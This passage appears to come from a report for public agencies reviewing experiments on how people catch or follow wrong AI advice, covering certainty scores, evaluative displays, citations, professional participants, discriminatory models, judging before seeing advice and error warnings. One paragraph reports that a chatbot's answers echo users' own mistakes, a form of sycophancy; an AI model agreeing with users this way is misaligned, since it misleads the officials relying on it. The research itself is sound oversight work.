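The experiment at Google DeepMind casts doubt on the second condition. Every verdict in the main results had a score of 62 per cent or less, a warning that the AI could easily be wrong. People who saw the verdict and the score still did worse than people without assistance on the cases the AI got wrong.

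Khanna and colleagues also tested certainty scores. Half their students saw a single recommended medicine, and the other half saw the AI's two most likely choices with percentages, such as 70 per cent for one and 30 per cent for the other. The researchers conclude that percentages made explanations more harmful, because explanations of wrong advice lowered students' performance by 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 points without.

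An agency should not take this as a reason to remove percentages. The draft's figures show that students with percentages did better on wrong advice, with or without an explanation:

| Percentage given to the correct medicine | One recommendation | Two choices with percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, no explanation | 10.4 | 18.2 |
| Wrong advice, explanation | 7.3 | 11.6 |
| Correct advice, no explanation | 89.0 | 85.7 |
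| Correct advice, explanation | 95.6 | 91.7 |

The 3.5-point difference between losing 6.6 points and losing 3.1 points could also easily be due to chance, since the draft's standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 3.2 points.

These results also do not show that the percentages themselves helped, because students who saw them also saw a second medicine, which was sometimes the right one. When it was, a student who copied the AI's 70 and 30 would have assigned 30 per cent to the correct answer. To isolate the effect of the percentages, experimenters would have to show both groups the same two medicines.

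An organisation can also use certainty scores to decide which cases people should examine. Jain and colleagues used the AI's answer for sentences where its certainty score was above 62 per cent and gave the rest to people. This combination was right for 89.3 per cent of sentences, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar division of work in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The gain was smaller, with accuracy rising only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. The AI was about as certain when it was wrong as when it was right, so the researchers could not use its certainty scores to identify the cases where a person would help.

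### Showing more than one answer

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. It rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when the AI was wrong. The display therefore helped people accept correct answers more than it helped them catch errors.

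Another approach, known as evaluative AI, sets out arguments for and against several answers without recommending any of them. For the permit, the screen might list the low salary as an argument for refusal and the recent degree as an argument against it, and the official would weigh them.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested the format on people who report illegal posts to social media platforms. EU law requires such reports to give reasons, and participants had to choose which provision of German criminal law a post had broken. The 450 participants, all living in Germany, looked through 12 posts, two of which were illegal. One group had no AI. Another group saw one provision highlighted, with a short reason for it. The evaluative group saw arguments for and against the possible provisions, with none highlighted.

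For each person with AI help, the researchers made the AI right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. In the evaluative format, the AI counted as wrong when it gave stronger arguments for an incorrect provision than for the correct one.

| | One highlighted provision | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
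| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The evaluative format raised accuracy by 28 points when the AI was wrong. With 150 people in each group, the true gain is probably between 17 and 39 points. The format helped most with plausible errors, such as classifying hate speech as incitement to commit crimes. It helped less when the wrong provision had nothing to do with the post, because people shown the highlighted suggestion already caught more of those errors.

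The 4.7-point loss when the AI was right could be due to chance, but it matters for an office where the AI is rarely wrong. If both figures are accurate, the evaluative format improves average accuracy only when more than about 14 per cent of suggestions are wrong. With 5 per cent wrong, it would lower accuracy by about three points. An agency might still accept that loss if a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary correction. It could also use the format only for cases likely to go wrong, as Sekwenz and colleagues suggest.

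It is unclear how much of the gain came from the arguments, because the researchers also removed the highlighted answer, and that alone may have made people think for themselves. A third AI group that saw one highlighted provision and the full set of arguments would separate the two effects. The accuracy tests compare the AI groups only with each other, so they do not show whether people with the evaluative format did better than people without AI.

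Participants also had to explain in writing why each post was illegal. The evaluative format led to better choices but did not improve these explanations. An agency therefore can't assume that officials who write good reasons have caught more errors.

### Recommendations with citations to the file

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a system that lets reviewers check each recommendation against the documents. The system is for Los Angeles debt cases in which the defendant has not responded and the creditor asks to win by default. Court staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor and found that 4 per cent had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

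The system first searches the file for relevant quotes and tables and confirms that they appear there. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and gives a short explanation. A reviewer can click on each quote to see the original page. If the system reports that the last payment was on 4 December 2022, for example, the reviewer can check the date in a few seconds.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the system, after 80 minutes of training. Students with the system judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and were 25.9 per cent faster. The largest gains were on requirements that involve searching many pages for one fact. On the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing, accuracy rose from 78 to 88 per cent.

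The students caught most of the system's naturally occurring errors, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students had judged correctly. The researchers do not consider the problem solved.

No group saw the recommendations without citations, so the improvement may have come from the recommendations alone. The system judged most requirements more accurately than the unassisted students did, so students could have improved by agreeing with it. Adding a third group that saw the same recommendations without citations would test whether citations help people catch wrong recommendations.

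### Errors that the reasons leave out

Citations, like visible rules, are most useful for catching a wrong input or a misread document. They are less useful when the adviser's rules leave out an exception, because the reasons on the screen can all be true even though the advice is wrong.

An AI that reads medical images can also give sound reasons for a wrong conclusion. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with written explanations, visual explanations, both or neither. The written explanations led them to rely too much on the AI. Correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong, and people did worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained many mistakes.

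Experimenters should therefore plant errors in the reasons separately from errors in the suggestions. If every wrong suggestion comes with an obviously faulty reason, the test will make explanations look more useful than they are. The test should also include correct suggestions with faulty reasons. An official who rejects one of these has made the wrong decision but has at least read the reason, and a simple count of underreliance would not record that.

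An agency could start by testing links to the original page as a way to catch typing mistakes and misread documents. To catch exceptions missing from the system's rules, it needs a display that draws attention to facts the suggestion ignored, such as a note about an unusual feature or an argument for the opposite decision. A system with no information about the graduate exception cannot list it as an argument, but it could still point out that the suggestion did not use the diploma in the file. A fluent explanation or a high certainty score is more likely to lead the official to agree with the suggestion than to notice an error.

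## Choosing who decides: what experiments with civil servants, teachers and other professionals found

Most participants who tested these displays were students, online workers or other members of the public, and most participants in the Dutch immigration experiment were also students. They are easier to recruit than officials, but an agency wants to know what its own staff would do. Officials know the subject better, have to answer for their decisions and may have used similar systems for years. These differences could make them better at catching errors, or more used to letting them pass.

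Three large experiments tested Dutch civil servants, Greek teachers, and hiring and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Their results are hard to compare because each research team defined a wrong suggestion differently. The civil servants saw a score that conflicted with other evidence, the teachers saw a grade that contradicted an answer key, and the hiring and banking staff saw recommendations that took gender and nationality into account.

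### Lay people and professionals on the same kind of task

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares earlier experiments by who took part. Five of those that found automation bias used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers judged things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three experiments in which experts did a task from their own job found much weaker evidence of it. Four others found none, and all four used experts on familiar tasks. The survey suggests that the online workers had no incentive to check the advice properly. But they also knew less than the experts and did different tasks, so incentives may not explain the difference.

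A better comparison gives both groups the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were university-educated and about the same age. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

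Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of cases, compared with 11.6 per cent for the public. (A summary table in the paper gives 14 and 23 per cent.) Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and suggest that military education and experience with AI may be the reason, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this.

The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by switching to a recommendation, even a doubtful one, so some of the difference between the groups may come from skill at recognising aircraft. The public also took part earlier, in 2022, while the cadets took part in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

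Cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the source of the recommendation as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The public hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign that they adjust their trust sensibly. But the "extensively tested" source was no more likely to be right in this experiment, so paying attention to the description could not help anyone catch errors.

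### Dutch civil servants and the teacher with the low score

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes three experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants acted as board members of a secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance.

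The three scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher who scored 4 always had a positive or mixed evaluation, and one of the other two had a negative evaluation. Participants therefore had to choose between dismissing the teacher with the lowest score and dismissing the one with the worst evaluation. The researchers told half of them that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that consultants had. They based the scenario on Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite a good record.

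The table shows how often participants followed the score and dismissed the teacher who scored 4, and how often they dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation.

| | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, first experiment: followed the score | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Citizens, first experiment: dismissed the third teacher | 11.2% | 7.1% |
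| Citizens, second experiment: followed the score | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Citizens, second experiment: dismissed the third teacher | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Civil servants: followed the score | 4.8% | 8.6% |
| Civil servants: dismissed the third teacher | 6.0% | 7.5% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected automation bias to make people follow the algorithm more often than they followed the consultants, but their experiments did not show this. In the two citizen experiments combined, the difference was 0.6 percentage points, and the true difference probably lies between about −2.5 and +4 points. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants.

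This test would miss people who rely too much on any expert advice, human or automated. But few participants followed the score at all, and nearly as many chose to dismiss the third teacher, who was not the weakest on either source of evidence. Some of those who seemed to follow the score may have read the table carelessly or chosen that teacher for other reasons.

The score also may not have been wrong. The experiment had no correct answer, only two conflicting pieces of evidence, and the researchers told all participants that the score had predicted teachers' performance with 95 per cent accuracy. A participant who believed that figure had a good reason to dismiss the teacher with the 4. The 86 per cent of civil servants who instead chose the teacher with the worst evaluation may have been ignoring good advice rather than resisting bad advice.

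Determining which would have required some cases where the score was clearly right and others where it was clearly wrong. Each participant made only one decision, and the score always conflicted with the evaluation. The experiment therefore shows how often participants followed the score in one kind of conflict, but not how well they could tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

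The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, or following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or a prior belief. For half the participants, the researchers gave the teacher with the lowest score a common Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a typical Dutch one. They analysed only the answers of participants of Dutch descent.

| Followed the score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
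|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Citizens, all | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Civil servants, all | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens dismissed the low-scoring teacher more often when she had a Moroccan name, but the evidence is fairly weak. The p value is 0.042 if the test counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted, and 0.083 if it counts those in either direction. When the researchers left out participants who had misread the task, the difference shrank to 9.5 against 7 per cent and was no longer significant.

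Nearly all the difference came from citizens who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought it came from an algorithm, the name made a difference of only one percentage point. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected algorithms to make selective adherence worse, because people might feel freer to act on a prejudice when a seemingly neutral number supported it. They found no sign of this, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

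The design also cannot separate selective adherence from ordinary discrimination against the teacher. Only the lowest-scoring teacher ever had a Moroccan name. The result would have been the same whether participants wanted to dismiss her regardless of her score or trusted the score more because it matched a stereotype. An experimenter could separate the two by also giving the Moroccan name to higher-scoring teachers, or by adding a group that sees no scores.

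Among civil servants the effect was reversed. They were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan name, whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants.

### Did the childcare benefits scandal make officials wary?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the civil servants were reacting to recent news. The Dutch tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality as one factor, to select childcare benefit claims for officials to examine by hand. The authority wrongly accused thousands of families, many with roots abroad, of fraud and demanded repayments that drove some into bankruptcy. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in mid-January 2021, and the researchers questioned the civil servants between 2 and 22 February.

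The timing makes this a natural explanation, and a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a government algorithm. The results also support it. Civil servants followed the consultants about as often as citizens did (8.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent) but followed the algorithm less than half as often (4.8 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent). If they had just been more careful readers than citizens, they should have followed both kinds of score less often.

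The researchers' other evidence, a comparison of civil servants who did and did not know that public bodies used algorithms, is weaker than it looks. The 498 who did not know followed the algorithm in 6.9 per cent of cases and the consultants in 8.8 per cent, which is not a significant difference. If the two labels were about equally common among these people, the published figures imply that those who did know followed the algorithm in about 3.5 per cent of cases and the consultants in about 8.5 per cent. The gap would then be about 5 points among those who knew and 2 points among those who did not, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. People who know about government algorithms may also differ in other ways, such as working with data.

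Civil servants also spared the Moroccan-Dutch teacher when consultants had scored her, which distrust of algorithms cannot explain. Alertness to ethnic discrimination seems a more likely reason. The scandal could have caused both reactions, but so could a wish to give respectable answers, since a panel with links to the government had sent the survey. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider this possible but less likely than a sincere reaction to the scandal.

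Nobody had given civil servants the same task before the scandal, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. A researcher could test it by repeating the experiment now, or by reminding a random half of participants of the scandal before they decide. An agency that runs its own test should note what was in the news at the time, because officials who are on their guard a month after a scandal may not be a few years later.

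### Greek teachers and a grade that was plainly wrong

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greek schools a task with a correct answer. Each teacher saw one piece of student work from their own subject with a grade of 5 out of 10, and a checklist that marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw work with one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the other half that an AI had.

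Teachers then entered their own grades. The table shows how far these were, on average, from the correct grade. Anyone who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points off.

| Average distance from the correct grade | Colleague's grade | AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested grade too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Suggested grade too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were further from the correct one if they believed the suggestion came from an AI. The raw difference was 0.20 points, or 14 per cent. Adjusting for the teachers' age, education, usual strictness and other characteristics raised it to 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, and the true figure probably lies between 8 and 36 per cent. When the suggested grade was too lenient, believing it came from an AI made no significant difference.

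The label matters less than the failure of both groups to fully correct the error. Although the checklist made the correct grade clear, the average teacher removed only about half of the error when the suggested grade was too harsh and less than 40 per cent when it was too lenient, even if the suggestion came from a colleague. These averages don't show how many teachers caught the error. An average distance of 1.5 points from the correct grade could mean that half the teachers left the 5 unchanged and half gave the correct grade, or that everyone moved halfway.

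It is also unclear how much of the remaining error the suggested grade caused, because every group saw one. Some teachers may be reluctant to give anyone a 2. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a follow-up trial that adds a group that sees no suggested grade and another that sees the AI's grade with a short explanation.

The direction of the error matters in these tests because a grade that is too harsh resembles a wrongful refusal, while one that is too lenient resembles a wrongful grant. But the Greek experiment can't separate the effect of direction from the effect of the work's quality, because the suggested grade was always 5, which was too harsh for good work and too lenient for poor work. An experimenter could isolate the effect of direction by taking work that deserves a 5 and suggesting a 2 to some teachers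 and an 8 to others.

The evidence that harsh and lenient errors differ in their effects is also weaker than the evidence for the harsh case alone. The estimate for lenient grades is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, though the researchers report a significant difference when they analyse both together. The public preregistration by Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, describes a planned comparison of the two labels with 600 teachers and does not mention harsh and lenient errors.

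### Which teachers deferred most to the AI

With harsh grades, the AI label had the largest effect on these teachers:

- those who taught humanities (0.53 points)
- those who described themselves as good with technology (0.49 points)
- those under 51 (0.46 points)
- those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44 points)

The effect was small and could have been zero among older teachers, science teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues warn that the estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

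*AI blind spot*, a Monash Business School article about the study, describes the younger, better-educated and tech-confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade, but the study's figures do not establish that. They compare how each group of teachers treated an AI's grade with how it treated a colleague's. Younger teachers could have corrected the AI as well as older teachers did, and still show a large difference because they were especially good at correcting colleagues. An agency that wants to know which staff miss the most errors should compare their catch rates directly.

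The reason for the deference is also uncertain. Megalokonomou says in the Monash article that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". After grading, the researchers asked teachers how able, fair and responsible the grader seemed, and calculated that perceived ability accounts for about 73 per cent of the label's effect on harsh grades. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, even when the grade was harsh, so it is hard to see how they could have deferred to it because they thought it more competent. They may also have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit the grade they had just given.

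### Hiring and banking staff with a discriminatory AI

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating against groups of applicants. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

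The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to play the applicants. These participants added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for job performance, and received money they could partly pay back as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

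Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The AI graded both applicants and showed how much each characteristic had counted for or against them. The researchers told professionals with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Professionals earned more if the applicant they chose performed well.

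People followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, but they relied little on either. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most of them would have earned more money by following the AI consistently, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe this low reliance as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Because people relied so little on either AI, the two rates could hardly have differed, so their similarity is not strong evidence that people are indifferent to discrimination.

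The generic AI still changed who got chosen. Small shifts in individual choices were enough to change the outcome for a whole group. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

### Why discrimination is a different kind of failure

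In the permit example, an official can catch the error by finding the diploma in the file. But a hiring manager who checks an applicant's file against the generic AI's recommendation may find no mistake. Suppose the AI recommends a man over a woman with the same qualifications, and he turns out to be faster at adding up. The prediction was right, but the AI still counted her gender against her. On the researchers' data, the generic models were about 92 per cent accurate, compared with 85 per cent for the fair ones.

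The researchers had warned these professionals, and the screen showed a minus next to "female", so they also did not have to detect anything. They had to decide whether fairness mattered more than the AI's prediction when their pay depended on performance. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would put its interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

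EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) argues that organisations should stop relying on individual overseers and instead set clear rules for overriding algorithmic advice, train staff and monitor outcomes. This fits the evidence. A pattern that appears only over hundreds of decisions is easier to see in an office's statistics than in a single file, so more careful reading would not solve this problem.

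The follow rate on wrong suggestions needs a definition that suits bias. An experimenter could enter each application twice, changing only the gender, and count the suggestion as wrong if it differs between the two versions. The experimenter could instead compare how often each group succeeds with and without the AI, as the Joint Research Centre did. An agency should report these results separately from its catch rate for factual errors, because staff who spot every wrong salary may still pass on a biased recommendation.

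### Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

Expertise seems to help most when it lets people reach the right answer on their own. The cadets recognised more aircraft and changed their answers less. In the skin-condition experiment by Xu, Hu and colleagues, experienced doctors benefited from an AI's explanations even when it was wrong, while lay people did worse.

However, it is not a reliable defence. The Greek teachers were grading work in their own subject with the answers marked for them, and still left much of the error uncorrected. Los Angeles caseworkers gave up many answers on easy questions after a wrong suggestion, and physicians in Pakistan made worse diagnoses with flawed advice despite 20 hours of training on AI.

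Experts can also be too reluctant to take advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as if the two were independent.

Results from lay people therefore probably overstate how often a skilled official would accept a wrong suggestion in a routine case. They may be a fair guide when the case involves a rare legal exception that the official has never met, because the official then knows little more about it than a lay person would.

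Experience with a particular system may matter as much as experience with the job. An official who has seen a system fail on recent graduates will check its advice on the next one, but may stop checking after it gets a thousand cases right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that deference could grow as officials get used to accurate systems. None of the three large experiments tested this, because the systems were new to every participant. Records from working offices, such as a child-protection hotline, are better suited to testing it.

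### Recruiting officials

The best participants are people who decide the same kind of case at work. The Dutch civil servants worked for ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies, but their jobs did not include deciding whether to dismiss a teacher. An experienced permit officer is a better participant in a test of permit decisions than a senior official from another department.

Such people are scarce, as Janssen and colleagues discovered at the immigration service. Other researchers found several ways to reach professionals:

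| Participants | How researchers reached them | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch civil servants | E-mails to a government-run survey panel, with two reminders | 1,345 of 3,294 (41%) |
| West Point cadets | E-mail from the director of a compulsory course | 236 of 529 (45%) |
| Greek teachers | School e-mail lists, regional school boards and professional forums | 1,339 took part |
| Hiring and banking staff | Commercial panels of professionals | 1,411 took part |

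More than half of the invited civil servants and cadets did not take part. Volunteers may be more conscientious than their colleagues or more interested in technology. An agency that tests its own staff can reduce this bias by running the test during paid working hours and drawing participants at random from the staff list. It should also compare participants with non-participants using records it already has, such as age, years of service and past override rates. Staff are more likely to behave normally if the agency promises not to use individual results in performance reviews.

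A test needs fewer officials if each one decides more cases. Suppose an agency wants to detect a fall from 9 to 5 per cent in the share of wrong suggestions that officials follow, roughly the difference between the two labels in the Dutch civil-servant experiment. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the agency needs about 630 officials in each group if each sees one wrong suggestion. If each sees 15, and one person's answers have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, about 160 per group are enough. That is still more than many offices employ, so a small agency may have to look for larger effects or run the test with other agencies.

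Students are still useful for finding confusing instructions and broken screens before the real test. If the agency also gives a group of students the final set of cases, it can learn how well their results predict its officials' results and whether it can use students for smaller questions later. The comparison will be more informative if both groups first decide some cases without advice, because researchers can then compare officials and students of similar accuracy.

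Experimenters should record how long each official has decided this kind of case and how long they have used the system in question. A single label such as "experienced", which the Dutch immigration experiment used, would hide the fact that a caseworker with 20 years of service started using the system last month.

### Setting incentives

In most of these experiments, participants earned nothing extra for careful work. The Greek researchers donated €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, and the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course for finishing. By contrast, an official who wrongly refuses a permit at work may face an appeal, a complaint or a conversation with a manager.

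Paying for accuracy is an obvious substitute, but the payment determines what participants try to achieve. The hiring and banking staff earned more when their applicants performed well and lost nothing for discriminating. If an agency considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful grant, the deduction for a wrongful refusal should be three times as large. There should also be a deduction for rejecting a correct suggestion, or participants can protect their earnings by rejecting every suggestion.

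*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI more favourably. In an office, accepting a suggestion may take one click while rejecting it requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature. A test in which both take one click will probably overestimate how many errors officials catch at work.

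### Reproducing the workload

The experiments with professionals were also much shorter than a working day. The Dutch civil servants and Greek teachers each made one decision about a planted error, and the hiring and banking staff made 12. The cadets worked under time pressure, but limits of seven and ten seconds are more realistic for aircraft recognition than for permit applications. Goulas and colleagues note that time pressure, fatigue and unclear cases could make teachers either rely more on an AI's grade or judge more independently, and their experiment does not show which.

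An agency can use its own records to set realistic conditions. If its officials normally decide 25 applications a day, the test should give them 25, on their usual screens, with the usual phone calls and interruptions. The experimenters should place some wrong suggestions early in the day and others late, in random order, to see whether officials catch a smaller share of them as they tire.

To measure the effect of workload, the experimenters could randomly give some officials 25 cases and others 15 in the same number of hours, with the same share of wrong suggestions. If the officials with 15 cases catch many more errors, the agency can estimate what it would gain by hiring more staff. The experimenters should also compare how often each group rejects correct suggestions, because officials with more time may use some of it to find fault with good advice.

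## Changing the procedure so that people reject wrong advice

Besides reducing workloads, an agency whose officials miss too many errors can have them decide before they see the suggestion, warn them that the system makes mistakes, train them, or add a second reviewer. Any of these four changes could also make officials reject more correct suggestions, so a test has to measure how often they reject correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

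### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see a suggestion before they decide may anchor on it, which means they start from the suggestion and adjust too little. Officials who have to decide first read the file without that anchor, and a wrong suggestion then conflicts with a view they already hold. Having to decide first is an example of what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can take a shortcut.

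*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 150 members of the public in Spain. Its task was based on RisCanvi, a Catalan system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending and shows officials the rating before they confirm or change it. Participants read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third, and participants did not know how accurate it was.

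About half the participants first rated each case high, medium or low themselves, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. The others confirmed or changed the AI's rating first, then gave their own judgment with the AI's rating no longer on the screen.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: own judgment correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| AI right: own judgment correct in both cases | 35.1% | 63.2% |
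| AI wrong: correct when confirming or changing its rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first had not yet seen the AI's rating of that case, so both rows compare advice with no advice and are not strong evidence for or against judging first. Wrong advice made people much less accurate (first row), and correct advice made them much more accurate (second row).

The last row shows the decisions made with the advice on the screen, which are the ones that test whether judging first helps. Among people who had judged first, accuracy fell from 66.2 to 43.2 per cent after they saw the wrong rating, so at least 17 of the 74 gave up a correct answer. They still did 9 points better than the other group, but chance could easily produce that difference. The true effect could range from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 25.

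Only 25 of the 150 participants (16.7 per cent) accepted the wrong rating, 10 of whom had judged first. But only 58 gave the correct answer, and the other 67 chose "medium". If the experimenters had counted every rejection as a caught error, the catch rate would have been 83 per cent, more than twice the share of people who answered correctly. A permit official has no "medium" option and would have to grant or refuse the permit. An official who sets the amount of a benefit could compromise as these participants did, and the applicant would still get the wrong amount.

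### A second experiment with clearer cases

Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries. They used nine cases, three with wrong ratings, and removed the ambiguous witness statements. Participants now judged the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 (low) to 100 (high).

Wrong advice again affected these judgments. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for those who had seen it. When the statements pointed to guilt, the average was 80 for those who had not yet seen the wrong rating and 71 for those who had. Correct advice made no significant difference.

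Judging the cases before seeing the advice did little to improve decisions made with the advice on the screen. Of the people who judged first, 31.3 per cent correctly decided all three cases with wrong ratings, compared with 29.5 per cent of the others. At least one wrong rating was accepted by 21.1 per cent of those who judged first and 24.2 per cent of the others. Neither difference was significant. The researchers write that the wrong ratings reduced the performance of people who judged first to that of the other group, but only the first experiment supports this. In the second experiment, people used the 100-point scale before seeing the advice and a three-option scale afterwards, so the two sets of answers are not comparable.

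People who judge a case before seeing the advice might keep a wrong first answer even when the advice is correct. Neither experiment shows whether this happens, because the researchers do not report these people's final decisions in cases where the advice was correct.

Asking people to judge before they see the advice had better results in two earlier experiments that Agudo and colleagues cite. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before they saw wrong advice followed it less often and were more accurate. In Green and Chen's experiment, people estimated how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who estimated both before and after seeing an algorithm's prediction were more accurate than people who saw the prediction first or not at all. Judging first may therefore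 help somewhat, but people who have already reached the right answer can still abandon it after seeing wrong advice.

### Unsure officials and agreeable chatbots

A first judgment probably protects people from wrong advice only if they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The 27 participants switched to the AI's answer in 81.8 per cent of cases when they were least confident and in 35.9 per cent when they were most confident. The relationship held after the researchers allowed for whether the person and the AI were right. An official who is sure of the graduate exception may therefore stand by it, while one who half remembers it will probably accept the wrong advice.

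If the adviser is a chatbot, it should not see the official's first judgment. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied conversations in which people solved a ranking problem with a chatbot's help. Users' mistakes carried over into the chatbot's answers, which made both its advice and the users' final results worse. When an official's first judgment is wrong, typing "I think we should refuse this one, do you agree?" may lead the chatbot to repeat the mistake with better arguments.

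### Warning people about errors

A warning takes less effort than an extra step. It should lead people to compare each suggestion with the evidence, but a general warning does not identify which suggestions are wrong.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments in which participants classified 60 images by their mix of dark and light cells, with help from a simulated AI. The AI was wrong about ten images, all with the same 60–40 mix of colours. In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80 per cent were correct. In the second and third, which had 198 and 243 participants, some read a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased.

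The table shows how often people misclassified the ten images that the AI got wrong, and the ten equally mixed images with the opposite majority colour, which it got right.

| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First experiment: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| First experiment: no figure | 29% | 5% |
| Second experiment: general warning | 17% | 6% |
| Second experiment: no warning | 30% | 6% |
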